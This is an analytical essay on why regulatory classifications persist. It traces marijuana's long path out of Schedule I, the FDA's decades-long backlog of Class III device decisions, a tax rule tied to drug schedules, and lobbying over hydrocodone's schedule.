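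In *Marijuana and the Tyrannies of Scheduling*, Mikos argues that the DEA won't move a drug out of Schedule I without evidence that Schedule I's own restrictions make nearly impossible to assemble. Marijuana is the natural test of this argument because people have been trying to reschedule it for more than fifty years and have left a long record of why they failed.

### Four refusals

Marijuana was once an official medicine in the United States. According to the DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026), the United States Pharmacopoeia, a standard reference on medicines, listed a marijuana extract as early as 1850. A federal tax effectively prohibited the drug in 1937, and it disappeared from the Pharmacopoeia in 1942.

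Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970 but let any interested party petition for a change. NORML, a group that campaigns for marijuana reform, filed the first petition in 1972. Kreit recounts that the case lasted 22 years and produced four appeals court opinions. It ended in 1994, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the DEA's final refusal.

The DEA had issued that refusal in 1992, using a five-part test of accepted medical use. A drug had to meet every condition:

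1. Its chemistry is known and reproducible.
2. There are adequate studies of its safety.
3. Adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works.
4. Qualified experts accept it.
5. The scientific evidence is widely available.

Four of the five come from the rules for FDA approval. The DEA refused further petitions in 2001, 2011 and 2016, each time finding that marijuana had no accepted medical use.

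That finding was decisive because of another DEA rule. Since the 1970s the agency has insisted that any drug without an accepted medical use must be in Schedule I, however mild its risks. Mikos gives the example of a drug whose potential for abuse fits Schedule III and whose risk of dependence fits Schedule V, which would still go in Schedule I if it had no accepted medical use. In its 2016 refusal the DEA called comparisons of abuse potential "inconsequential" for a drug without an accepted medical use. Scientists can study a drug's harms from hospital and death records without handling it, but under this rule such work could not move marijuana out of Schedule I.

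In judging a drug's "potential for abuse," the DEA put great weight on how many people took it on their own initiative, so it counted marijuana's popularity as evidence of high potential for abuse. This made marijuana even harder to reclassify, because better research on its effects would not have made it less popular.

Conditions 2 and 3 fit the self-sustaining loop well, since they require the kind of study that Schedule I restricts. Condition 1 doesn't, because the obstacle is the marijuana plant's chemistry, which varies widely from strain to strain. Kreit considers that condition alone enough to have defeated every attempt to reschedule the plant. If the plant can never meet condition 1, free access for researchers would not have helped it pass the five-part test. Drug companies avoided the problem by purifying a single compound from the plant (Epidiolex) or making one in a laboratory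 (dronabinol), but only their own products changed schedule.

### The health department's test

In October 2022 President Biden asked for a prompt review of marijuana's schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services spent ten months on its evaluation and replaced the five conditions with two:

1. Licensed health professionals have widespread current experience of using the drug medically under state-authorised programmes, and the bodies that regulate medicine recognise that use.
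2. There is "some credible scientific support" for at least one of the medical uses.

By 2023, marijuana easily passed the first part of the test. The department counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorised to recommend it and over six million registered patients across 43 states and other jurisdictions.

For the second part, the FDA reviewed the science on seven conditions and found enough support for three: pain, loss of appetite caused by illness, and nausea and vomiting, usually from chemotherapy. It did not find enough support for the other four, including anxiety, so the second part did exclude some conditions.

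Pain had the most evidence. An FDA witness, Chiapperino, testified at the 2026 hearing that the agency had considered 39 randomised trials and eight observational studies, most of which it set aside because of bias. Overall, the data showed a small benefit, with stronger support for pain from nerve damage. Among outside reviews, the National Academies had found "substantial evidence" of benefit in 2017, a continuing federal review found small effects, and a University of Florida team found supportive data but described the results as inconclusive or mixed.

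The department also dropped the DEA's approach to abuse, which gave so much weight to how many people took a drug. It compared what happened to the people who took each one. After adjusting for the number of users, it put overdose deaths involving marijuana alone at 0.14 per 100,000 people, compared with 4.79 for cocaine and 22.22 for heroin.

### The 2024 legal opinion

The two tests gave opposite results, so the attorney general asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether passing the new one was enough. *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana*, the office's reply of 11 April 2024, called the DEA's approach "impermissibly narrow" and concluded that a drug can establish an accepted medical use by passing the health department's test, even if it fails the DEA's.

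The opinion leaves the DEA some discretion. According to the opinion's official summary, the DEA can reject the department's conclusion that a drug has an accepted medical use, but it must accept the scientific and medical findings behind that conclusion until formal rulemaking begins. After that, the DEA still owes those findings "significant deference".

The DEA could, in principle, write a third test. Its lawyers accept that any such test would have to consider whether the medical community currently uses the drug and what science supports that use. They pointed out that nobody at the hearing had proposed one. They also argued that the opinion itself binds the agency, a question on which the judge had asked for briefs.

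Accounts differ on whether the DEA accepted the new test. Mikos writes that it did, under prodding from the Justice Department's lawyers, while Kreit says that the attorney general accepted it and the DEA conspicuously did not. The notice proposing the move supports Kreit. David Pozen observed in Balkinization's *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024) that the attorney general had signed it, although the DEA's administrator had signed other recent ones. The notice also stated that the DEA had not yet decided which schedule was right. Two years later, under another administration, DEA lawyers were defending the new test before a judge.

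### From proposal to hearing

In May 2024, the attorney general published the proposal to move all marijuana to Schedule III. According to FDA Law Blog's *Buckle Up* (2024), he found "substantial evidence" at this early stage that marijuana did not belong in Schedule I, and thought its lower potential for abuse favoured Schedule III over Schedule II.

A proposal of this kind can lead to a hearing before a judge who works within the DEA. The Moritz College of Law's *Federal Marijuana Reform Timeline* (2026) describes the first attempt at such a hearing. In October 2024 the DEA sent the judge a list of 25 participants. Two parties asked the judge to remove the DEA as the proposal's advocate, and the judge refused. The hearing was due to start on 21 January 2025 but never reached a decision, and the Justice Department formally ended that round in April 2026.

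By then President Trump had issued an executive order, on 18 December 2025, directing the attorney general to finish the process "in the most expeditious manner" the law allowed. On 23 April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, announced a new hearing on the full proposal. He also immediately moved FDA-approved and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III, a step the Justice Department (2026) presented as a response to the president's order.

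Blanche made the immediate move by the treaty route, which skips the usual findings, so he did not have to show that marijuana passed either test of medical use. The DEA had used the same power for Epidiolex in 2018. But in 1977, in a case brought by NORML, the appeals court had ruled that the DEA must sometimes get a health evaluation even when it acts under a treaty, for instance when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. Blanche replied in his order, published by the DEA, that the department's 2023 evaluation had already met that requirement.

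The 1961 drug treaty has its own schedules, which work differently from the American ones. Its Schedule IV adds restrictions to those in its Schedule I, and for decades cannabis was in both. In December 2020 the United Nations Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 27 to 25 to remove it from Schedule IV. Cannabis stayed in the treaty's Schedule I, so countries still had to license growers and limit use to medicine and science. The vote did not change marijuana's place in American law. Blanche relied on the Justice Department's view that the American Schedule III, with a few added controls, could meet the treaty's remaining obligations.

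The April order and the full proposal then proceeded separately (Ropes & Gray, *Clearing the Haze*, 2026). Challenges to the order went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In September the court denied a request from a drug-testing industry association and a pharmaceutical company to suspend the order while the case continued (Angell, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*, 2026). On 24 November opponents filed a brief calling the order an "audacious agency overreach" (Angell, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*, 2026).

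Marijuana companies too have gone to court over the restrictions that came with the move. Angell's *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions* (2026) reports that a federal court paused DEA rules on medical marijuana in late November. Companies and states had said the rules would upend markets and patients' access.

The hearing on the full proposal to move marijuana to Schedule III ran from 29 June to 15 July 2026. The judge, Derek Julius, ruled beforehand that the government had the burden of proof because it was proposing the change (Marijuana Moment, *DEA Judge Issues Order Laying Out Process For Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing*). Every outside party that the DEA admitted was understood to oppose the change (Law360, *DEA Picks Only Pot Foes To Join Rescheduling Hearings*), so the government had to make its case by itself.

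Julius paused the case on 29 September to consider the federal audit of drug scheduling. In October he refused to reopen the hearing for testimony about the audit but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). The parties filed their final briefs in early November, and by early December he had made no recommendation. Whatever he recommends, the DEA makes the final decision.

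### New evidence or a new test

Kreit concludes that the government changed its mind about marijuana because the health department had abandoned the DEA's tests. Marijuana use had not collapsed, and the plant's chemistry had not become reproducible. Mikos also attributes the change to the use of a new test.

The government's own case at the hearing supports them. DEA lawyers asked the judge to find that marijuana has no consistent, reproducible chemical profile, which means it would still fail the first of the five conditions. Bertha Madras, an addiction expert who testified for the opponents, said the studies were too weak for FDA approval. The lawyers replied that FDA approval was the wrong standard, but did not argue that the studies would meet it. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026), the opponents' closing brief cited the DEA's own pharmacologist 25 times, and the government's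 cited her once.

But the new test would not have helped the petitioners of 1992. State medical marijuana laws date from 1996, when California passed the first, so there were no state programmes in which doctors could have gained widespread experience. Each test can be applied to the evidence of each period:

| | Evidence of 1992 | Evidence of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| DEA's five-part test | No accepted medical use (the DEA's decision) | Almost certainly no accepted medical use |
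| Health department's two-part test | Almost certainly no accepted medical use | Accepted medical use (the department's finding) |

The answer changes only when the new test is applied to the newer evidence. The most important new evidence was the spread of medical practice, which the old test did not count. The clinical trials mattered less because they only had to provide some credible support, though by 2017 the National Academies thought they provided much more than that for chronic pain.

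Under the five-part test, marijuana's tier was not sticky before 2023. If the criterion was instead the wording of the Act, and the Justice Department's lawyers read it correctly, the tier became sticky sometime between 1996 and 2023, once enough doctors were recommending the drug. The date is hard to narrow further because the department has not said how many doctors or states count as "widespread".

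### How much research Schedule I prevented

Scientists need federal approval to work with any Schedule I drug and must follow tight rules once approved. Marijuana is also difficult to obtain because, to comply with the 1961 treaty, the DEA has to buy the crop from registered growers, set the price and sell it to approved buyers. Kreit notes that the trials needed for FDA approval are also extremely expensive.

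Even so, researchers studied the drug a good deal. The FDA had 39 randomised trials on pain alone to consider, far more than the two in the invented example. Some of the 39 may have tested extracts or synthetic versions rather than the plant, because reviews of this kind often include them. For loss of appetite caused by HIV, the health department noted that there was less evidence on the plant than on synthetic products such as dronabinol.

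Data also came from outside clinical trials. Minnesota and Maryland surveyed patients in their medical programmes, and most reported no side effects. Companies also managed to complete the studies behind all six exits from Schedule I before 2026. But these successes don't show how many studies researchers abandoned or never started.

Schedule I probably slowed marijuana research and changed what people chose to study, but some of the shortage of large trials would have existed anyway. A company that wins approval for a purified compound can sell it as a branded medicine. A company that paid for large trials of the plant would be helping every grower in the country, so few would want to do it even if marijuana were in a lower schedule. Nobody can measure how much of the shortage Schedule I caused, because nobody can observe how many trials researchers would have run if Congress had chosen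 Schedule III in 1970.

The April 2026 order removed one of the barriers to research. Registered researchers can now get marijuana from state-licensed suppliers that have a federal registration, without being penalised for the source. This lets them test the products that patients take.

### Why the DEA wanted trials

In 1992 the DEA defended its strict standard by arguing that patients and doctors in the nineteenth century had chosen medicines freely, often on anecdote alone. It said Congress began to intervene in 1906 because the public was dissatisfied with the results. In the DEA's view, accepting a drug without trials would be a return to that system.

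This argument is serious because pain and nausea often improve on their own, and patients who expect relief tend to report it. Unlike a count of practitioners, a randomised trial can separate those effects from the drug's. The FDA itself warned that the state surveys may overstate good experiences because of how patients responded. Thirty thousand doctors could be authorised to recommend a treatment that barely works, and the new test's only safeguard against this is its second part, which requires only "some credible scientific support".

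Even the requirement for reproducible chemistry has a purpose. If strains differ, a trial of one is a poor guide to another. The health department acknowledged that no unified controls cover how growers and manufacturers make products for the state programmes, and that this raises concerns about safety and quality. Kenneth Finn, a pain specialist who testified for the opponents, had recommended marijuana to patients in the past and thought it probably had some benefit. Finn's main objections were to the dosing and quality control. (DEA lawyers asked the judge to give this testimony no weight because Finn had disregarded instructions to witnesses, but they quoted it anyway.)

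Opponents raised other dangers at the hearing, including drugged driving, use by adolescents and difficulties with workplace drug testing. DEA lawyers called much of this irrelevant, or an argument against legalisation, which the hearing was not considering. They were right as far as medical use was concerned, but the Act also requires officials to consider risks to public health, so evidence about driving and adolescents has some relevance to the choice of schedule. It is less clear that this evidence supports Schedule I, since alcohol, which is not scheduled, did worse than marijuana on many of the measures the health department used.

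The two sides differ most over the word "accepted". The DEA took it to mean roughly what the FDA would approve. The Justice Department's lawyers thought this confused acceptance with approval, which a separate law governs. The lawyers' reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but that doesn't make acceptance by doctors the best basis for drug policy. Someone could think that the lawyers read the Act correctly and that Congress should amend it to require trials.

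### The other drugs in Schedule I

Mikos expects the health department's new test to do little for the roughly 150 other drugs in Schedule I, though several, including LSD, MDMA and psilocybin, have shown some promise as medicines. The DEA's test requires trials that Schedule I makes very hard to run, which Mikos calls the "Tyranny of the Scientists". The new test replaces this with a "Tyranny of the Majority", because doctors cannot gain widespread experience with a Schedule I drug until many states authorise its medical use, and advocates must first persuade a majority of voters in each of those states.

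The new test is therefore circular too, because Schedule I prevents ordinary medical practice, and the lack of that practice then counts against moving a drug out of Schedule I. Marijuana met the new test because states legalised its medical use despite federal law, which the federal government often chose not to enforce. Even then, 27 years passed between California's law and the department's finding. Mikos doubts that any other drug will follow the same path soon.

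Mikos overstates the difficulty of the DEA's test by calling its demands "virtually impossible" for a drug already in Schedule I. The earlier exits from Schedule I show that a company with a promising product can complete the trials and win approval. Mikos's argument is more convincing for drugs that no company has a reason to develop, and for substances that stay in Schedule I when a product made from them changes schedule.

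It is too early to judge the prediction about the new test. DEA lawyers cited testimony in their brief that the government has already used the test in other scheduling matters, but they didn't name the drugs or the results. Kreit, who focuses on how courts will read the Act, expects a larger change. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Kreit argues that this decision, together with the split between the DEA and the health department, will probably force the DEA to give up its old approach to the scheduling criteria. Both predictions could be right, since a court could throw out the DEA's test and most drugs could still fail its replacement.

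Mikos proposes giving medical use less weight. The DEA would stop insisting that a drug without an accepted medical use must be in Schedule I, at least when the drug lacks a high potential for abuse. Evidence of low harm could then be enough to move a drug out of Schedule I, and researchers can often collect that evidence without giving the drug to anyone.

The difficulty comes from the Act's wording. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, while Schedules II to V all require an accepted medical use. A drug with neither a high potential for abuse nor an accepted medical use therefore fits no schedule. The DEA has put such drugs in Schedule I, the strictest tier. Mikos thinks that choice conflicts with the text and serves no useful purpose, but putting them in any other schedule would also require officials to ignore a condition Congress wrote.

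## Procedure, workload and rules built on a tier

A tier can outlast the evidence behind it even when the studies exist and nobody misreads them. Changing a tier takes staff time and can end in a lawsuit, and officials have other work. Companies, investors and lawmakers also make plans that assume the tier will stay, so a later change would disrupt more people. Social scientists call this second effect path dependence.

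Workload alone can cause long waits. Suppose 26 products are in the wrong tier, every reviewer agrees where each one belongs, and the agency can complete three reclassifications a year. The last product will wait almost nine years (26 ÷ 3 ≈ 8.7). In 2009 the FDA had a list of 26 undecided device types, and it took ten years to get through them.

### Has rulemaking seized up?

To move an item to another tier, a federal agency usually has to write a regulation. It publishes a proposal, invites public comments, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Opponents can then ask a court to strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious".

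McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that the once simple rulemaking procedure had become so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. Courts expected detailed answers to technical objections, presidents ordered economic analyses of major rules, and Congress required analyses of the effects on small businesses. Scholars call the result ossification.

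McGarity (2013) told a Senate subcommittee in *Justice Denied* that an agency that has completed one long rulemaking has "every incentive to leave well enough alone", because revising the rule would require another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must re-examine its national air quality standards every five years, but it has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit forcing it to. Agencies also become less willing to experiment, because a rule that turns out badly is hard to undo.

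Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked the argument against the records of the Department of the Interior, which regulates mining, endangered species and other matters. They collected 2,792 rules proposed from 1950 to 1990 and looked for the final version of each. McGarity dates the problem to the second half of the 1970s, so they compared rules proposed up to 1975 with later ones.

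| | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Of those, final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Of those, final within a year | about 90% | about 65% |

The department also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period. It was clearly taking longer to make rules, but it had not begun abandoning more of them. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), by the same authors, looked at all federal agencies since 1983 and found no sign that procedure systematically hampers them. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

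McGarity narrowed the claim in response, conceding that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones, but maintaining that it does not for "high stakes" rules that companies will spend heavily to fight. Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, added that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, a fair test of whether they are too slow.

The Interior data partly support McGarity. Deciding whether a species is endangered is a kind of classification, and people often fight over it. Between 1974 and 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished a little under 60 percent of its endangered-species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all of its other rules. The law set a one-year deadline for some of the endangered-species rules.

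*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), which McGarity co-wrote, traced 183 rules at three agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73 percent of them at least once. The law lets agencies skip public comment for minor, uncontroversial changes, but a change of tier seldom qualifies because the companies it affects rarely consider it minor.

This evidence has a larger gap. Yackee and Yackee measure delay from the date an agency publishes a proposal, and they acknowledge that their data would miss any rules that officials never proposed because the procedure was too daunting. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise?*, gives a similar warning about EPA rules, which generally took one and a half to two years. Finding the rules an agency never proposed requires a list of the decisions it was supposed to make, and such a list exists for medical devices.

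### The device backlog

When Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, many devices were already on sale. More than 170 types ended up in Class III, where a manufacturer normally has to show that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical studies. *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) explains that requiring this evidence at once could have cut patients off from devices they relied on. Manufacturers could therefore use an easier route temporarily.

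That route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without clinical data. According to the FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, the arrangement was supposed to be temporary, until the agency either required full approval for each type of device or moved it to a lower class.

The work went slowly. The FDA published the last of its original classifications in 1987, and the law made it wait 30 months after classifying a type before demanding approval applications. The agency drew up priority lists in 1983 and 1989, and in 1990 Congress told it to collect the manufacturers' evidence and decide on the remaining types. Even so, the FDA's *Preamendments Class III Strategy* (1994), a memo to its division directors, counted 117 types on which the agency had not begun to act.

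The memo sorted those 117 devices by likely outcome. The FDA expected 42 to stay in Class III and thought 31 were strong candidates for Class II. The other 44 had fallen into disuse or limited use. So the agency had at least a provisional view of where most of the 117 belonged, 25 years before it finished deciding.

Handling devices in groups let the FDA settle 69 types with two rules. In September 1995 it proposed to require approval applications for 43 types, and its final rule of September 1996 required them for 41. These seem to have been mostly the disused devices, so few manufacturers would have had a reason to object. In March 2000 a second rule, *Reclassification of 28 Preamendments Class III Devices into Class II* (2000), moved another 28 types to Class II.

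The FDA had proposed moving 38 device types to a lower class but left ten of them out of the 2000 rule. For six of the ten, it had no guidance to serve as "special controls", the device-specific rules that apply in Class II, according to the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet's *Reclassification of preamendments devices*. Staff had to write these rules before they could lower a device's class. The FDA also had trouble getting evidence. In August 1995 it ordered manufacturers to submit safety and effectiveness data on some of the older devices, and close to the deadline a year later, The Gray Sheet reported that only about 10 percent had done so.

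In January 2009, with 26 types left, GAO's *Medical Devices* urged the FDA to finish the job. FDA officials agreed that it was important but gave no time frame, as the consumer group Public Citizen complained. The agency asked manufacturers for information in April and set up a dedicated programme late in the year. Money was a long-standing problem, and the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes decades in which Congress gave the FDA more duties than it funded.

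The FDA's *515 Project Status* lists all 26 decisions, the last made in 2019. Mooghali and colleagues found none that rested on a newly conducted clinical study. The agency had longer recall records by then, and these mattered a good deal for some devices. For many of the others, it could probably have made the same decision years earlier.

### Strict on paper, light in practice

While they waited, all 26 types were officially in the strictest class, but manufacturers sold them under rules lighter than those of Class II.

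| FDA's decision | Types | Rules before | Rules after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in Class III | 10 | General rules, 510(k) clearance | Full approval |
| Move to Class II | 10 | General rules, 510(k) clearance | 510(k) clearance plus special controls |
| Split between the two | 6 | General rules, 510(k) clearance | Full approval for some devices, 510(k) clearance plus special controls for the rest |

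All 26 decisions tightened the rules, including the ten that lowered a device's class. Anyone counting downward moves would record those ten as deregulation.

For the ten types that stayed in Class III, the temporary permission to sell them under lighter rules was sticky, rather than the tier itself, since the FDA eventually confirmed the class it had first given them. The other sixteen did have a sticky tier in the strict sense, at least in part, but their manufacturers would hardly have noticed because they had been using the usual Class II route to market all along.

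Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket, were among the ten. In the 1994 memo, the FDA put both types on a list of 15 high-priority devices, which it judged to pose an unreasonably high risk to public health because nobody was resolving the questions about them. The agency planned to propose requiring approval for the hips that same year, but it did not issue the final orders until 2016.

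By then an estimated 500,000 Americans had received such a hip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. Many patients around the world suffered serious harm and needed another operation to replace the implant. Nobody can say how many of these injuries an earlier decision would have prevented, because studies done before sale might have missed failures that take years to appear. But an earlier decision would have forced manufacturers to produce clinical evidence or stop selling the hips, which they did not have to do for 22 years after the FDA identified the risk.

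### How comparison carries a class forward

The temporary route also kept adding devices that depended on it. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the first ten years after the 1976 law, over 80 percent of new Class III devices reached the market by comparison with an older device. Each took on the older device's class and its lighter rules.

GAO's *FDA's Implementation of Premarket Notification* explained in 1988 that this kind of clearance means only that a device is no less safe and effective than a comparable device from before 1976, not that it is safe and effective. Small differences between models can also add up. Suppose each new model of an implant wears out 5 percent faster than the one before, a difference too small to notice without a clinical trial. The tenth new model would wear out 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as fast as the original, even though every model passed its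 comparison with the previous one.

Manufacturers also won clearance for small heart pumps, which doctors thread through a blood vessel to support a failing heart, by comparing them with the pumps that surgeons use during bypass operations. When the FDA finally reviewed the bypass pumps in 2015, it found that the newer pumps differed significantly from them and lacked enough evidence of safety and effectiveness. It moved the bypass pumps to Class II and required full approval for the newer ones.

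The Institute of Medicine warned that because the law makes the FDA accept any marketed device as a comparator, flawed decisions "become embedded and must be perpetuated". This overstates the problem a little, since the FDA can stop this by requiring approval for every device of that type. But under the rules described in the 1994 memo, all the manufacturers affected would have at most 90 days to apply or stop selling.

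Defibrillators for public places had been sold under the temporary rules for decades, which made those rules hard to end quickly despite the devices' poor safety record. In the three years before the FDA decided in 2015 to keep them in Class III, more than 40 recalls had affected over two million devices. Some commenters feared that requiring approval would make defibrillators scarcer and more expensive. The FDA gave manufacturers an extra 15 months to apply, so that the devices would stay available.

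### New types of device

A new device with no suitable comparator is placed in Class III by default, and the full approval requirement applies immediately. In a rule on its classification procedures, the FDA (2018) lists three ways to avoid this requirement: the agency can grant a De Novo request, reclassify the device, or find it substantially equivalent to one that does not need approval.

For decades, two Class III devices could face very different rules depending on whether their type was on sale before 28 May 1976. A low-risk device of a new type needed full approval or a successful De Novo request, while a new metal-on-metal hip needed only a comparison with an existing device.

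The FDA grants dozens of De Novo requests a year, but it took ten years to decide the last 26 device types in the backlog. Both tasks require the agency to judge which class a device belongs in. With De Novo, though, a manufacturer wants an answer and supplies the evidence, and no competitor has to take a product off the market as a result. The agency's pace under those conditions suggests that the difficulty of judging a device's class did not cause the backlog's delay.

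### The 2012 law

In July 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to decide on a device in the backlog, or reclassify an older device on new evidence, by administrative order instead of regulation. The FDA had to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing the order. This should have spared it some of the requirements that McGarity blames for ossification. However, the law also required the FDA to hold a meeting of outside experts on each decision.

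If rulemaking had been the main obstacle, the remaining decisions should have come faster after the change.

| | Late 2009 to July 2012 | July 2012 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Regulation | Order |
| Types decided | 7 | 19 |
| Decisions per year | about 2.7 | about 2.6 |
| Kept in Class III | 6 | 4 |
| Lowered or split | 1 | 15 |

Overall the pace did not change. It was higher if measured only through the end of 2016, by which time the FDA had decided 17 of the 19, or nearly four a year. The last two were electroconvulsive therapy machines and another device that passes a current through the head.

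This is a weak test because the two groups of devices were different. Six of the first seven types stayed in Class III, whereas most of the later ones needed special controls, which take time to write. The switch may also have caused some delay if devices halfway through rulemaking needed new proposals and expert meetings. But the FDA already had the manufacturers' information from 2009 and a team working through the list, which would have helped it under either procedure.

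The 2012 law also renewed the fees that device companies pay the FDA, although the agency could generally spend them only on reviewing products before sale. Around the same time, the FDA began a wider review of its approval requirements, and by May 2015 it had identified 21 product codes that might move from Class III to Class II (Eisenhart, 2015, *FDA Identifies More Than 20 PMA Devices Eligible for Reclassification*). The FDA's yearly counts start too late to show whether reclassifications rose after 2012, and these other changes would make it hard to attribute a rise to the new procedure alone.

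The FDA estimated that updating its regulations to match the new procedure would cost about $2 million over ten years, partly because of the extra expert meetings, and save about $50,000 in paperwork. It did not estimate the value of quicker decisions. The update was itself a regulation, which the agency proposed in March 2014 and which took effect in March 2019. Commenters generally supported the new procedure but objected to changes to the class definitions in the same proposal, and the FDA dropped nearly all of those changes.

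The old procedure was quick when nobody used the devices any more or when the special controls already existed. It dealt with 41 device types in one regulation and 28 in another. Replacing regulations with orders did not reduce the work that the remaining devices needed.

### A tax rule tied to the drug schedules

Path dependence can also come from laws that have nothing to do with the product's safety. Section 280E, a tax rule from 1982, lets sellers of Schedule I and II drugs deduct what they paid for their stock, but not expenses such as rent and advertising.

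Suppose a shop sells $1,000,000 worth of marijuana that cost it $600,000, and spends another $300,000 on running the business. Its profit is $100,000. At the federal corporate rate of 21 percent, its tax would be

without the rule: 0.21 × $100,000 = $21,000

with the rule: 0.21 × $400,000 = $84,000

The shop pays 84 percent of its profit in tax because of its product's schedule. Congress wrote the tax rule 14 years before California passed the first state medical marijuana law, so it almost certainly did not have licensed shops in mind.

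The tax rule also makes some moves between schedules matter far more than others. A move from Schedule I to Schedule II would leave the shop's tax bill unchanged, while a move to Schedule III would cut it by three-quarters. Nothing in the scheduling criteria corresponds to that difference, and the health department's evaluation had no reason to examine it.

It is much less clear that the tax rule helped keep marijuana in Schedule I. A rule attached to a tier can create opponents or supporters of change, depending on whom it hurts. Most manufacturers in the device backlog could sell under the temporary rules, so they had little reason to want a decision. Marijuana sellers were losing money every year the drug stayed in Schedule I. The Treasury had the opposite interest, because moving the drug costs it revenue, but there is no sign that this delayed the decision.

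The partial move of April 2026 freed only state-licensed medical sellers from the rule, so a medical shop and a recreational one with identical costs can now owe very different amounts of tax. If companies reorganise themselves around that difference, they will have a financial stake in any later attempt to move the line between the two.

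## Lobbying over tiers

People who lose or make money because of a strict tier have a reason to lobby officials over where to draw its boundary. Their lobbying could keep a product in its first tier or help move it out.

A few words in a rule can decide which tier a product falls in. The original drug schedules put the opioid painkiller hydrocodone in Schedule II, with an exception that put products in Schedule III if they combined up to 15 milligrams per dose with an effective amount of a non-narcotic ingredient. American pharmacies filled nearly 137 million prescriptions for hydrocodone combinations in 2013, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Deleting the exception would put all of them under the stricter rules of Schedule II.

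### Who has a stake

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why small groups with a lot to lose often organise better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a stricter tier for a drug would cost five manufacturers $20 million each and benefit 50 million other people by $3 each. The public would gain $150 million and the manufacturers would lose $100 million. Now suppose that a $1 million campaign changes the chance of the move by ten percentage points. The campaign is worth

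0.10 × $20,000,000 = $2,000,000 to one manufacturer

0.10 × $3 = $0.30 to one member of the public

Any one of the manufacturers would pay for the whole campaign by itself. An opposing campaign would be worth $15 million to the public as a whole, but no member of the public would pay for one alone.

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (Peltzman, 1976) added that politicians need support from more than one group, so they seldom give an industry everything it wants. If the harm to the public grows, a politician's best compromise shifts, and a tier that lobbyists had successfully defended may change.

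Firms usually want a lighter tier for their own products, but may want a stricter one for a rival's. *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design* (Lawrence and Pozen, 2026) cites a report that marijuana companies pressed for a ban on intoxicating hemp products, which Congress had accidentally legalised in 2018. The hemp companies, which owed their business to that mistake, lobbied to keep the products legal.

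Agencies can have a stake too. The DEA both schedules drugs and enforces the criminal law on them, so a strict schedule gives it more to enforce. Public-interest groups have no product to sell, but some take money from companies that do. This makes it hard to tell whether a patient group that opposes a stricter tier is speaking for patients, its donors or both.

### Fifteen years to move hydrocodone

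Vicodin and similar pills combine hydrocodone with acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol. Meier and Lipton (2013), in *F.D.A. Shift on Painkillers Was Years in the Making*, report that when these pills were first classified in the 1970s, drug companies persuaded Congress to put them in the less strict schedule. The companies argued that the added acetaminophen would discourage misuse and make the pills more effective.

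Ronald Dougherty, a doctor with a clinic near Syracuse, New York, petitioned the DEA in 1999 to move the pills to Schedule II. More of the clinic's new patients were addicted to legal narcotics such as Vicodin than to illegal ones such as heroin.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Dougherty petitions the DEA |
| 2004 | The DEA asks the health department for an evaluation |
| 2008 | The health department recommends staying in Schedule III |
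| 2009 | The DEA asks again and sends new data |
| May and June 2012 | The Senate votes for Schedule II, but negotiators with the House remove the provision |
| January 2013 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 19 to 10 for Schedule II |
| December 2013 | The health department recommends Schedule II |
| August 2014 | The DEA issues its final rule, effective 6 October |

In 2008 the FDA, which does the health department's evaluations, argued that people were less prone to abuse the combination pills than Schedule II drugs. Emergency visits and other signs of harm had risen, but the FDA compared them with the number of prescriptions. If one drug causes twice as many emergency visits as another and doctors prescribe it four times as often, it causes half as many visits per prescription. Dividing by prescriptions made a large difference because hydrocodone pills were so common. According to Roll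 Call's *Painkiller Reclassification in FDA’s Hands* (2012), about 47 million patients received them in 2011, compared with about 15 million for combinations containing oxycodone, a similar opioid in Schedule II.

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state with many overdoses, tried to bypass the agencies with an amendment to move the pills. The Senate accepted it by unanimous consent on 24 May 2012 (Senate Democrats, *Amendments to S.3187, the FDA user fees bill*, 2012).

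The opponents, including the American Medical Association, generic drug makers and chain drugstores, said that patients would find it harder to get treatment. Under Schedule III a patient could get refills for six months before seeing a doctor again, twice as long as under Schedule II. Pharmacies also worried about their own costs. Pharmacy Times' *Pharmacy Groups PDUFA Amendment Threatens Most Vulnerable Patients Increases Drug Costs* sets out their argument that most pharmacies would need larger safes and that some states would make them count their stock pill by pill.

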